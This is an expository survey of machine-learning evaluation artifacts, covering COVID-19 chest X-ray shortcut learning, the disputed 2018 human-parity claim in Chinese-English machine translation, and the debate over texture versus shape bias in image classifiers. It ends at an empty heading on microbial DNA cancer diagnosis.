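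The most thorough investigation was DeGrave, Janizek and Lee's *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, which came out as a preprint in autumn 2020 and in a journal in 2021. They trained networks on 408 COVID-19 images from the web and the NIH collection, using the same method as the published systems. The networks did very well on held-out images from these sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on the first collection, although the Spanish images all came from one region.

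DeGrave and colleagues looked for other explanations. Simpler networks had the same problem. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some patients might have had no visible signs of disease, but the gap remained when the researchers counted only patients whose radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

The researchers then swapped the side markers between one positive and one negative X-ray. The network's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell to about 1/280 of their previous value for the positive one. Of 1,000 random patches of the same size that they swapped instead, at most four had a larger effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they tended to appear in the COVID-19 images, also raised the odds.

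The networks could also learn real signs of the disease. A second kind of network, which altered X-rays to make them look positive or negative, changed the cloudiness of the lungs as well as the markers and borders. DeGrave and colleagues still concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of the disease. This was partly an inference, since they could not measure how much of the performance that remained on the Spanish images also came from shortcuts.

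Some shortcuts work in many hospitals, so a network that relies on one can still pass external validation. Doctors everywhere order portable X-rays for very ill patients, as Zech had pointed out, so a network that recognises portable machines might do well at a new hospital without detecting pneumonia. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in X-rays from hospitals they had not trained on.

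Like Zech's team, they studied networks they had trained themselves. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the developers of the published systems had usually described how to build them but not released the trained models. *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) partly fills this gap with tests of three published designs, including COVID-Net. All three had AUCs above 0.93 on COVIDx, the public collection most closely associated with COVID-Net, and did far worse on other data. In 500 heatmaps of COVIDx images, the highlighted areas were often bone or soft tissue instead of lung.

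Few patients were probably harmed. A 2021 article from the University of Washington's Allen School mentions evidence that several hospitals had installed COVID-Net, possibly only for research. DeGrave thought that clinical use of such systems was "rare or nonexistent", since doctors could diagnose COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

### None of 61 studies fit for clinical use

In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) searched for papers from 1 January to 3 October 2020 on diagnosing COVID-19 or predicting its course from chest X-rays or CT scans. They kept 319 papers after screening the full texts, and examined in detail the 61 that met their documentation standards. They judged that none of the models in those 61 papers was of potential clinical use.

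This was hard to tell from the reported accuracy, which ranged from 88% to 99% among studies using common network designs on X-rays. Some studies had used children as the uninfected group, so a network could do well by telling children from adults. Anyone could contribute images to some of the public collections, and researchers could not confirm that the patients had COVID-19. One team had leakage between its training and test data because the dataset it believed was external contained the two datasets its training images came from.

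Reporting checklists make problems easier to find but do not prevent them. In their review, Roberts and colleagues screened 254 deep-learning papers with CLAIM, a checklist of what a paper on AI in medical imaging should report. They excluded 215, most often for not explaining how the final model was chosen. Of the 61 papers that passed the review's screening, 54 still had a high risk of bias in their patients, data or analysis, and the other seven were unclear on at least one of these.

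Only 13 of the 61 papers reported external validation, and one of those was the study with the leak, so the true figure was 12, or about 20%. This was two years after Zech's study had shown why such tests were needed. The rate was similar among the 37 deep-learning papers that passed the screening, 8 of which had external validation.

Outside tests have become more common since then, though not universal. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pneumonia* records whether each study included one. A 2024 study of severe pneumonia had no outside test. It used CT scans of 115 patients from a single hospital, and its best model had an AUC of 0.975 on one set of patients and 0.857 on another. A 2023 study of 2,763 patients from four sites did use an external dataset.

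Careful work on COVID-19 X-rays produced lower scores that dropped less on images from other sources. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) describes a model with an AUC of 0.82 on its own source and between 0.79 and 0.82 on outside ones. Those scores are well below the ones that made the early systems look ready for hospitals, but they are better evidence of how such a model would perform on new patients.

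### Better labels and the remaining hospital signature

Dataset builders worked on the labels first. *CheXpert* (2019), the paper on Stanford's collection of 224,316 X-rays, added an "uncertain" label to the usual positive and negative, so that a radiologist's "possible pneumonia" no longer had to count as a yes or a no. Later that year, panels of radiologists decided the labels of the test images together for Google Research's *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels*. Neither change removes the features of an X-ray that reveal which hospital it came from.

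Other researchers built tools to look for such signatures. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that each respond to one known cue, such as the sharpness of a picture. If such a network can separate positive from negative images in a collection, a model trained on that collection could use the cue as a shortcut. The researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx but not in three collections put together by medical professionals. Those three could still contain shortcuts that the researchers did not test for. AutoQC, a 2025 program described in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, checks a whole collection for features such as text and unusual positioning, and selects images for a person to review.

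Much current research relies on the large public collections, which still carry these signatures. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, examined four: ChestX-ray14, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest, one of the Spanish collections that DeGrave's team had used. A network could identify which collection an X-ray came from with almost perfect accuracy. As with Zech's hospital classifier, this shows that the artifact exists, but not that a model trained to detect disease uses it.

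They also trained seven widely used network designs on each collection and tested them on the other three. Performance fell substantially, especially in F1. They had used only X-rays taken with the beam passing from back to front, so differences in beam direction could not explain the decline. Label errors might explain some of it. When two radiologists checked a sample from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, they often disagreed with the public labels. In one case, the labelling program had marked a patient as having pneumonia based on a report that ended "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia."

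## Machine translation: the 2018 claim of human parity

In March 2018, four months after the CheXNet announcement, researchers at Microsoft reported that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. By August, two groups outside the company had shown that the test favoured the machine. The artifacts were in the choice of test sentences and the way people rated the translations. Unlike the chest X-ray networks, the system had not learned a shortcut.

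### Microsoft's test

WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, holds a yearly competition between translation systems. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) used the 2,001 Chinese sentences from the 2017 news competition. Bilingual crowd workers saw one sentence and one translation at a time, and used a slider to rate, from 0 to 100, how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. The team included deliberately damaged translations to catch careless workers, and standardised the scores because some people rate more generously than others.

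| Translation | Average score | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's best research system | 69.0 | 0.237 |
| Human, from scratch | 68.5 | 0.220 |
| Human, correcting Google Translate | 67.3 | 0.141 |
| Sogou, best system of the 2017 competition | 62.3 | −0.094 |
| Human, WMT's official translation | 62.1 | −0.115 |
| Microsoft's public translator | 56.0 | −0.398 |
| Google Translate | 54.1 | −0.468 |

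The team defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of the machine and human translations. The top two rows met that definition. Hassan and colleagues warned that the result might not carry over to other languages or subjects, and that the system still made mistakes. In a sample of 500 sentences, 7.6% of its translations contained an incorrect word and 5.5% left words out. The team also released the translations and all the ratings so that others could check the claim.

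Microsoft's researchers expected scepticism because similar announcements had proved too optimistic, and their claim did meet with it. Google had written in 2016 of "bridging the gap" between human and machine translation, and soon after Microsoft's paper, SDL said it had "cracked" Russian-to-English. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) called such claims "hyperbolic" in *Attaining the Unattainable?* and used Microsoft's released data to test its claim of human parity.

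### Chinese sentences that began in English

WMT used the same texts to test translation in both directions. Its organisers took about 1,000 sentences from Chinese news and 1,000 from English news, and had each set translated into the other language. Half of the "Chinese" sentences in Microsoft's test were therefore translations from English, which the system translated back into English.

Translators tend to simplify a text and make it more explicit, and researchers call the resulting language translationese. Toral and colleagues compared the vocabulary of the two halves by dividing the number of different words by the total number of words. In samples of equal length, this ratio was 13% higher for the sentences first written in Chinese.

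They then had five people rank three translations of each sentence: Microsoft's, Google's and the human one made from scratch. Two of the five were professional translators, and three were bilingual language-technology researchers. They worked through 49 news articles in order and could see the sentences before and after the one they were judging. A program called TrueSkill converted the wins and losses into ratings:

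| Sentences | Raters | Human | Microsoft | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | all | 1.59 | 1.23 | yes |
| First written in English | all | 0.77 | 1.06 | no |
| First written in Chinese | all | 1.94 | 1.20 | yes |
| First written in Chinese | professionals | 2.25 | 1.20 | yes |
| First written in Chinese | non-professionals | 1.32 | 0.94 | no |

The professionals saw a wider gap than the others and agreed with each other more often, though there were only two of them.

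Simple source text may not be the only reason the machine did well on the sentences originally written in English, which came from just eight articles. One began as "An open, industrial loft in DTLA gets a cozy makeover" (DTLA is downtown Los Angeles). It was translated into Chinese, and the human translation back into English read "A comfortable makeover was provided to the open factory building design of DTLA". Microsoft's system produced "DTLA's open-plan factory loft has undergone a comfortable makeover", which both professionals preferred. Toral and colleagues suspected that inexperienced translators had produced the human versions, or had lightly corrected a machine's output.

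Their reanalysis of Microsoft's own ratings is better evidence because it keeps the same raters and procedure. Microsoft's system scored more than 6 points out of 100 higher on sentences first written in English, and Google's more than 10 points higher, but the human score hardly changed. On sentences first written in Chinese, the human translations led Microsoft's by about 5 points. This lead just missed significance in a model of all the ratings (p = 0.06) but was significant in a model of only the sentences first written in Chinese. The system therefore failed Microsoft's own definition of parity on news originally written in Chinese.

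### Errors that only a whole article reveals

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, examined a different weakness. Microsoft's raters had judged sentences in random order, so they could not notice when one sentence clashed with another. Läubli and colleagues hired professional translators, who averaged 13.7 years of experience, to compare the human translation with Microsoft's, both in single sentences and in whole articles. The translators chose the better version or declared a tie. Four of them saw the Chinese and judged accuracy, while four others saw only the English and judged its quality.

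| Judged on | Unit | Chose human | Chose machine | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | sentence | 86 | 103 | 0.244 |
| Accuracy | article | 104 | 74 | below 0.05 |
| Quality of the English | sentence | 106 | 66 | below 0.01 |
| Quality of the English | article | 99 | 44 | below 0.001 |

One article was about a new app, which the human translator called "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. Microsoft's system, which translated each sentence separately, called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Each name might seem acceptable in a single sentence, but a reader of the whole article would think there were three apps.

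The p-values compare each row with an even split. They don't test whether moving from sentences to articles changed the translators' preferences. A simple comparison of the proportions suggests that the move changed preferences for accuracy (p about 0.01), but the smaller shift for quality of English could easily be chance (p about 0.16). Both of these p-values are somewhat too low, because the calculation assumes that every choice was independent, although a few people made all of them.

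Läubli and colleagues used only articles first written in Chinese, so translationese can't explain their result. When experienced professionals judged the accuracy of these sentences one at a time, they leaned slightly towards the machine. Läubli and colleagues suggest this may be because most of those who judged accuracy were native speakers of Chinese, and so more tolerant of a literal translation. Microsoft's crowd workers had leaned towards the human translations of such sentences. Both studies found that the claim of parity failed, but they differ on whether replacing the sentences first written in English would have been enough to show it.

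Both papers came out in August 2018, five months after the claim they corrected. None of their authors worked at Microsoft, although Hany Hassan, who led the Microsoft study, commented on a draft of Toral's paper.

### Parity as a failure to find a difference

Another weakness was in Microsoft's definition, which counts a missed difference as parity. A test can miss a real difference if it has too few ratings. The probability that a test detects a difference of a given size is called its statistical power.

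Microsoft's team had the same set of sentences rated three times. In the second and third rounds, with roughly 600 ratings per translation, the corrected Google translations tied with the human translations made from scratch. When the team pooled all three rounds, the corrected translations were significantly worse. The translations had not changed, so whether they reached "parity" depended on which ratings were counted.

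Pooling more ratings could also have separated Microsoft's system from the human translation from scratch. The team collected ratings on three other sets of sentences, again with just over 600 per translation, and each time the human translation scored higher than every version of the system. On two of the sets, it led the best version by 0.10 and 0.08 standard deviations. A lead of 0.08 had been enough to separate it from the corrected Google translations in the pooled ratings. The team chose not to pool the three other sets because doing so might have distorted the standardised scores.

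Two years later, researchers were still arguing about how to test for parity. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* appeared in April 2020. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* followed in May and dealt with newer claims from the 2019 competition.

### What WMT changed

Toral and colleagues had recommended using texts first written in the source language, hiring professional translators as raters, showing them whole documents, and having experienced professionals translate the test texts from scratch. From 2019 on, WMT's organisers reformed their evaluation along these lines. The public X-ray collections were not reformed to the same extent.

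The first and third changes lasted. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that every source text in the 2025 competition was originally written in its source language, and cites Toral's paper among its reasons. Raters judged passages within their documents and, for speech, could watch the original video.

WMT also changed its rating method after *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), adopting Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Under MQM, professional translators record each error's type and severity, and a formula turns the errors into a score. In 2025, WMT used MQM for two language pairs. For the other fourteen, it used a cheaper variant in which raters mark errors as minor or major and then give a score from 0 to 100 themselves.

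WMT only partly followed the advice to use professional raters. In 2025, professional translators rated the translations for some languages, but for others the raters were a paid online crowd or a group at Charles University in Prague that included linguists and students.

### Machines against professional translators since 2022

Machine translations still outranked many human ones under the stricter rules. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, found that the human translations ranked first in WMT's MQM ratings for five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but for none of the three pairs in 2024. The exception in the earlier years was Chinese to English, the direction of Microsoft's claim, where the human translation came 12th of 16 in 2023. Raters found errors in 87% of its passages, so it may have been a weak translation, but the share was almost as high for the English-to-Chinese human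 translation that came first in 2022.

The 2025 competition did not include Chinese to English. It had human translations for 15 pairs, and they finished in the top group in six. In the other nine, at least one system did significantly better. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched or beat the human translation in ten. These are eight of the pairs:

| Language pair (2025) | Raters | Human translation | Best system |
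|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | professional translators | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| English to Estonian | professional translators | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| English to Japanese | translators or linguists | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| English to Chinese | translators or linguists | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | online crowd | 78.5 | 77.0 |
| English to Ukrainian | online crowd | 87.3 | 90.3 |
| English to Russian | online crowd | 70.5 | 83.4 |
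| Czech to German | university group | 82.8 | 90.7 |

The human translation reached the top group in five of the six language pairs that professional translators or linguists rated, but in only one of the nine that the crowd or the university group rated. This fits Toral's finding that non-professionals see a smaller gap between human and machine translation, but the languages also differed. Icelandic and Estonian, for example, have far less text for a system to learn from than Russian or German.

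Kocmi and colleagues also caution that the human translations came from agencies of varying quality, without the checking that a published book or a sworn translation gets, and that the ratings may partly reflect the raters' taste. Outscoring a human translation also does not always mean that a system translates well. In English to Maasai, Gemini scored 9.8 out of 100 and the human translation 9.6, and the organisers called the translations into Maasai largely unusable. Still, the 2018 correction does not show what machines can do now. By 2025 the best systems matched or outscored agency translations in most of the language pairs tested, on whole documents that the organisers had often selected for difficulty.

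The competition also revealed a new scoring artifact. A system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but human raters usually placed it lower. The organisers think this may be because its developers had trained it on automatic metrics similar to those that produced the ranking. WMT (2026) announced that the 2026 competition would no longer use automatic scores to decide which systems people rate, except to remove obviously broken ones.

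The same announcement dropped the last of Toral's recommendations. It encouraged translators to correct machine output instead of starting from scratch, and said that many language pairs would have no human translation. The instructions for a related WMT (2026) task on automatic scoring confirm that any reference translations would be machine output that people had corrected or software had selected.

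Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026, *In the Blind*) built such machine-made references for 16 language pairs, ten of which had no human reference. WMT's raters scored these references alongside the competing systems. The references did about as well as the strongest systems where the selection program had kept a translation from a leading model, and up to 17 points worse where it had not. Without an unaided professional translation, the 2026 competition can rank machines against each other but can't repeat the comparison Microsoft attempted in 2018.

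## Object recognition: texture, shape and a disputed correction

The dispute in object recognition was about what a good score meant. From 2012 on, neural networks named the objects in photographs with an accuracy that neither side questioned, although other researchers later checked it on newly collected pictures. Many scientists believed the networks recognised objects by their shapes. In November 2018, a team based in Tübingen, Germany, reported that the networks relied mainly on textures such as fur and skin. Almost seven years later, another team argued that the test behind that finding was flawed.

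### The belief in shapes

The photographs came from ImageNet, whose best-known benchmark has 1,000 categories. The networks were convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small filters across a picture to detect simple features such as edges. Each further layer combines features from a wider area. It seemed natural that the layers would combine edges into wheels and windows, and these into a car.

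Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues called this the "shape hypothesis" in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) and collected statements of it. Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton wrote in a 2015 review that the middle layers detect "parts of familiar objects", which later layers combine. In 2016 Kubilius and colleagues concluded from a long series of experiments that CNNs "implicitly learn representations of shape that reflect human shape perception".

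There was already some evidence that CNNs relied more on texture than on shape. In 2015 Gatys and colleagues reduced each picture to a statistical summary of its textures, and a simple classifier using only this summary did almost as well as the full network. In 2016 Ballester and Araújo found that CNNs were bad at recognising sketches, which keep an object's shape but not its texture.

### Cats with elephant skin

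Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle. They added 48 pictures of textures, three per category. The animal textures were usually close-ups of skin or fur, and those for manufactured objects often showed many objects of the same kind, such as bottles side by side. All four CNNs in the study classified all of these pictures correctly.

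The team first removed the texture from the pictures. CNNs did much worse than people on black silhouettes and line drawings, but they had never trained on such pictures, and CNNs often fail on any unfamiliar kind of image. A fairer test needed pictures that contained both texture and shape.

The team made these images with style transfer, which adjusts a picture until it matches one image in content and another in style. A neural network measures both. Roughly, content is which features appear where, and style is which features tend to appear together, wherever they are. Combining a photograph of a cat with a picture of elephant skin produces a cat's outline with a grey, wrinkled surface. The team made 1,280 of these "cue-conflict" images and excluded from the analysis the 80 whose shape and texture came from the same category.

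Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise. They then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons, and their instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. The CNNs classified the same images, and the team translated their answers from ImageNet's 1,000 categories into the 16. The result was a measure called shape bias:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape decisions}}{\text{shape decisions} + \text{texture decisions}}$$

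People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The four CNNs scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16). ResNet-50's top prediction for the cat with elephant skin was "Indian elephant", and none of its top three was a cat.

The shape bias formula excludes answers that match neither shape nor texture. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, later ran the test on their own ResNet-50, which chose the shape category for 11.7% of the images and the texture category for 48.4%. Its shape bias was therefore 11.7 / 60.1, or 19.5%, a figure that leaves out about 40% of its answers.

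Texture is not an artifact, because elephants really have elephant skin. Relying on it is a shortcut only in the looser sense, like recognising cows by the grass around them. Geirhos and colleagues corrected an explanation that the 2015 review had spread widely about three and a half years earlier. None of them had written the statements they corrected.

### Classifying by small patches

Brendel and Bethge, two members of the Tübingen team, also showed that ImageNet hardly requires a model to recognise whole objects. Their 2019 paper, *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, introduced BagNets, networks that examine only small square patches of an image. A BagNet calculates how strongly each patch suggests each category, then averages these values over the image. It ignores where the patches are, so it could not tell a bicycle from a pile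 of bicycle parts.

A BagNet using patches of 17 by 17 pixels, about 0.6% of the area of each 224-pixel-wide picture, had the correct category among its five best guesses 80.5% of the time. That equalled AlexNet, whose success in 2012 had started the deep learning boom. Patches of 33 by 33 pixels raised the figure to 87.6%, compared with about 93% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

Some of the useful patches contained artifacts in the strict sense. The BagNets often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because many of the photographs showed someone holding the fish.

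As with partial-input baselines, this does not prove that ordinary CNNs work the same way, so Brendel and Bethge looked for similarities between those networks and their own model. When they scrambled the layout of pictures but kept the local features roughly the same, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled pictures very hard to recognize. Newer and deeper networks combined information from distant parts of a picture more than VGG-16 did, so they resemble the model less.

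A 33-pixel patch can also hold a beak or an eye, which most people would call a small shape. The BagNets' success is evidence that local detail is enough to do well on ImageNet, whether or not that detail is texture.

### Changing the training pictures

If CNNs used texture because it was sufficient, making it useless should force them to learn something else. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. In the resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, texture no longer indicated the category. A BagNet with 9-pixel patches had the correct category in its top five for 70% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, but for only 10% of the stylized ones.

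A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for the same design trained on ordinary photographs. The team also tried training on both kinds of picture:

| ResNet-50's training | Accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Finding objects in PASCAL VOC (score) | Error on corrupted pictures (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 76.1 | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Stylized pictures | 60.2 | 70.6 | 77.3 |
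| Both | 74.6 | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then photographs again | 76.7 | 75.1 | 73.8 |

The paper's subtitle says that increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness, but the table supports this only in part. The network trained purely on stylized pictures was 16 points less accurate on photographs than the ordinary network, and slightly worse on this benchmark of noise, blur and bad weather. In separate tests it handled most distortions, though not blur, better than the ordinary network, and sometimes about as well as people. The improvements in the table came from training on both kinds of picture, so they may be due to more varied training rather than to shape bias itself.

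Hermann and colleagues found that much gentler changes to training also had a large effect. Developers usually train CNNs on random crops, which can be as small as 8% of the picture. Such a small crop often cuts off the object's outline but keeps its texture, so texture becomes a more reliable cue than shape. Switching to centre crops raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. Larger random crops combined with colour changes, blur, noise and longer training raised it to 62.2%, but reduced ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 71.1%.

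They also trained CNNs on pictures of a large letter made up of many copies of a small one. The networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, so convolution does not prevent a network from learning shape. Even networks with a strong texture bias retained information about shape. AlexNet mostly did not use this information in its answers, but a simple classifier could use one of its inner layers to identify the shape category of a cue-conflict image 77.9% of the time and the texture category 65.6% of the time.

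### Removing one cue at a time

By 2025 cue-conflict images were the standard test of which cues image classifiers use. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argued that a forced choice between two cues shows which one is more conspicuous, not which one a model needs for ordinary pictures. They also said that the test leaves out colour, and raised three other objections to its images and procedure.

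One objection was that the "textures" contained colours and small shapes. The crowds of bottles, for example, are full of bottle shapes. Another was that style transfer covers the background as well as the object, so the texture cue fills more of the picture. Geirhos and colleagues had run a control experiment with textures pasted only inside the silhouettes. The CNNs' texture bias was weaker there, as this second objection would predict, although the team considered those images harder to interpret.

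The remaining objection was that the human participants had answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which might have steered them towards shape. Another ten participants still showed a substantial shape bias when Geirhos and colleagues told them to go by texture. That could mean that people find shape hard to ignore, or that the icons kept drawing attention to it.

Burgert and colleagues replaced the conflict with removal. They took 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of the same 16 categories, and suppressed one cue at a time:

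- For overall shape, they cut the picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- For local shape, they did the same with a 6-by-6 grid.
- For texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges.
- For colour, they converted the picture to shades of grey.

Twenty people took part, each seeing only one version of any picture, and they chose from a list of written names instead of icons. The table gives the share of their original accuracy that people and some of the 12 models kept:

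| Accuracy kept (%) | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| CLIP, trained on pictures with captions | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
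| MobileNetV3, a small CNN | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy when much of the texture was removed, but only 28% after the finer shuffle. Burgert and colleagues concluded that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no built-in texture bias. Modern training, with stronger data augmentation and longer schedules, more than doubled the share of accuracy the same network kept after the finer shuffle.

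The conclusion about shape depends on the 6-by-6 column. The standard ResNet-50 lost more accuracy to smoothing (20.5%) than to the 3-by-3 shuffle (16.8%). It also lost about ten times as much to smoothing as people did, so in this experiment too it relied on texture much more than people did.

The finer shuffle also disrupts local texture. Its pieces are about 37 pixels wide, so almost any 33-pixel patch of the kind a BagNet uses would cross a join between unrelated pieces. A network that used only local texture could therefore lose accuracy. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that the artificial block edges may have affected the models, and that neither treatment completely removes the cue it targets.

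They also trained ResNet-50 networks on other kinds of picture, using five datasets in each field. On everyday photographs, shuffling did the most damage and smoothing did little. Medical networks generally depended more on colour, as expected for skin lesions or stained tissue, though not for chest X-rays, which have no colour. Smoothing texture greatly harmed networks for satellite and aerial pictures, probably because fields and housing estates look like patterns from above. If the useful cues differ this much between fields, a preference for texture or shape can't be a fixed property of the network design.

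The study appeared at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Its selection for an oral presentation put it in the top 0.35% of submissions, according to *New Study Challenges Long-Held Assumption About How AI "Sees" Images*, an announcement from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where three of the authors work.

### Replies from other groups

An accuracy drop depends on how much a model needs a cue and on how much useful information the treatment destroys. In Burgert and colleagues' own check, the 6-by-6 shuffle left only 18% of their measure of shape, while the smoothing filter left 52% of their measure of texture. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* that such measures are not on a common scale. Moving a picture five pixels sideways sharply lowers its shape score, although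 people can still recognise the object.

They proposed to match treatments by how much they blur the distinctions between categories. They described each picture with a fixed set of hand-designed features and calculated $J$, the spread between the category averages divided by the spread within categories. The damage done by a treatment is then

$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{treated}}}{J_{\text{original}}}$$

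where SDI stands for Semantic Degradation Index. A value of 0 means that the categories are as distinct as before. At similar values, all five CNNs they tested kept less accuracy when the team blurred the pictures than when it warped them to distort shape. This reversed Burgert and colleagues' result and again suggested that CNNs depend more on texture.

But besides matching, Jiang and colleagues also replaced the shuffle with warping, and the edge-preserving filter with an ordinary blur, which weakens fine edges along with texture. Their result could therefore partly reflect a loss of local shape. They also fitted the index, using up to 512 dimensions, to the same 800 pictures on which they measured the damage, so some of the original separation is probably specific to those pictures.

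In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) agreed with many of the complaints about cue-conflict images. In their study with 88 people, agreement on the shape category was fairly high (0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), but agreement on the texture category was only 0.29. In some images one cue had almost disappeared, as when elephant skin hid the shape of a keyboard.

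The measured shape bias also depended on the scoring method. When ImageNet-trained CNNs could choose any of the 1,000 categories, they named the shape in 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%. When the researchers considered only a restricted set of categories, the figures were 20% and 30%. Texture led under both methods, but the shape bias calculated from these averages (shape answers as a share of shape and texture answers combined) was 16% under the first and 40% under the second.

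Their own test presents shape and texture in separate, cleaner pictures, and ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, where 0.5 is neutral. But the researchers chose ten categories for their distinctive shape and ten for their distinctive texture. The result shows that ResNet-50 can use either cue when it is clear, but is weaker evidence of which one it uses for a typical photograph.

### Preference and dependence

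The two designs can give opposite results for the same model and both be correct. For example, a classifier might give three points to the category suggested by texture and two to the one suggested by shape. Texture then wins on every cue-conflict image, so the classifier's shape bias is 0%. But it still classifies an ordinary picture correctly if someone removes either the texture or the shape, because the points from the remaining cue are enough. The first test shows an extreme preference for texture, while the second shows that the classifier depends on neither cue.

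Cue-conflict tests are more relevant where a model may be given misleading pictures, such as a cat-shaped cushion with a leopard print, and cue-removal tests are more relevant where objects may be blurred or partly hidden. Neither measures how often a model uses a cue on normal photographs, where shape and texture nearly always agree.

Both experimental designs still contradict the old belief that CNNs with standard training recognise objects as people do. ResNet-50 chose texture far more often than people did when the cues conflicted, and it lost far more accuracy than they did when either texture or local shape was disturbed. Both designs also show that training matters a great deal. With different training, the same architecture's shape bias rose from 22% to 81%, and the accuracy it kept after the finer shuffle rose from 28% to 62%.

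The claim that texture matters more than shape in ordinary recognition is less secure. Burgert and colleagues' data conflict with Jiang and colleagues' on this point, largely because the two groups treat fine edges differently. A network that uses patterns a few dozen pixels wide could be using fur, the edge of an ear, or both. "Local detail" describes the evidence better than "texture" or "local shape", and it also fits the BagNet results.

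### Shape bias in larger models

Later models scored much closer to people on the original measure. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reported a shape bias of 87% for ViT-22B, a very large vision transformer. In this design, every patch of a picture can exchange information with every other patch. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, including Geirhos, tested models that combine vision and language in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024). Most had a shape bias between 53% and 74% when answering multiple-choice questions, and rewording the prompt could move one model's score between 49% and 72%. The paper also noted that classifiers built from image generators had reached human levels of shape bias.

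A higher shape bias does not necessarily mean that a model recognises shape better, because the ratio also rises when the model gets worse at recognising texture. When Kim and colleagues stored the numbers inside ResNets with less and less precision, shape bias rose even though the networks got worse at recognising both shape and texture.

In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) devised a test that avoids this problem. They generated pairs of pictures in which the same 16 square tiles are arranged to show two different things, such as a wolf and an elephant. A model earns a point only if it recognises both. With nine categories, guessing succeeds about once in 81 attempts, and making a model less sensitive to texture cannot raise its score.

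Training on stylized pictures greatly raised shape bias but had little or no effect on this score. Of two vision transformers with the same size and nearly equal accuracy on ImageNet, the one trained on category labels scored 24% and the one trained on pictures paired with text scored 78%. The best of the 86 models approached human performance, so by 2025 some networks did recognise objects by the arrangement of their parts, as people ten years earlier had believed CNNs did.

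Newer systems still differ from human vision. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, still describe the texture bias of ImageNet-trained CNNs as well documented. They tested current downloadable vision-language models on images that merge the coarse, blurry content of one picture with the fine detail of another. People named the coarse picture in 79.5% of their valid answers, while four models from the Gemma, InternVL and Qwen families did so in 42% to 60%. Explicitly asking the models for the coarse picture raised their range only to 57% to 68%.

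## Cancer diagnosis from microbial DNA: labels introduced by data processing

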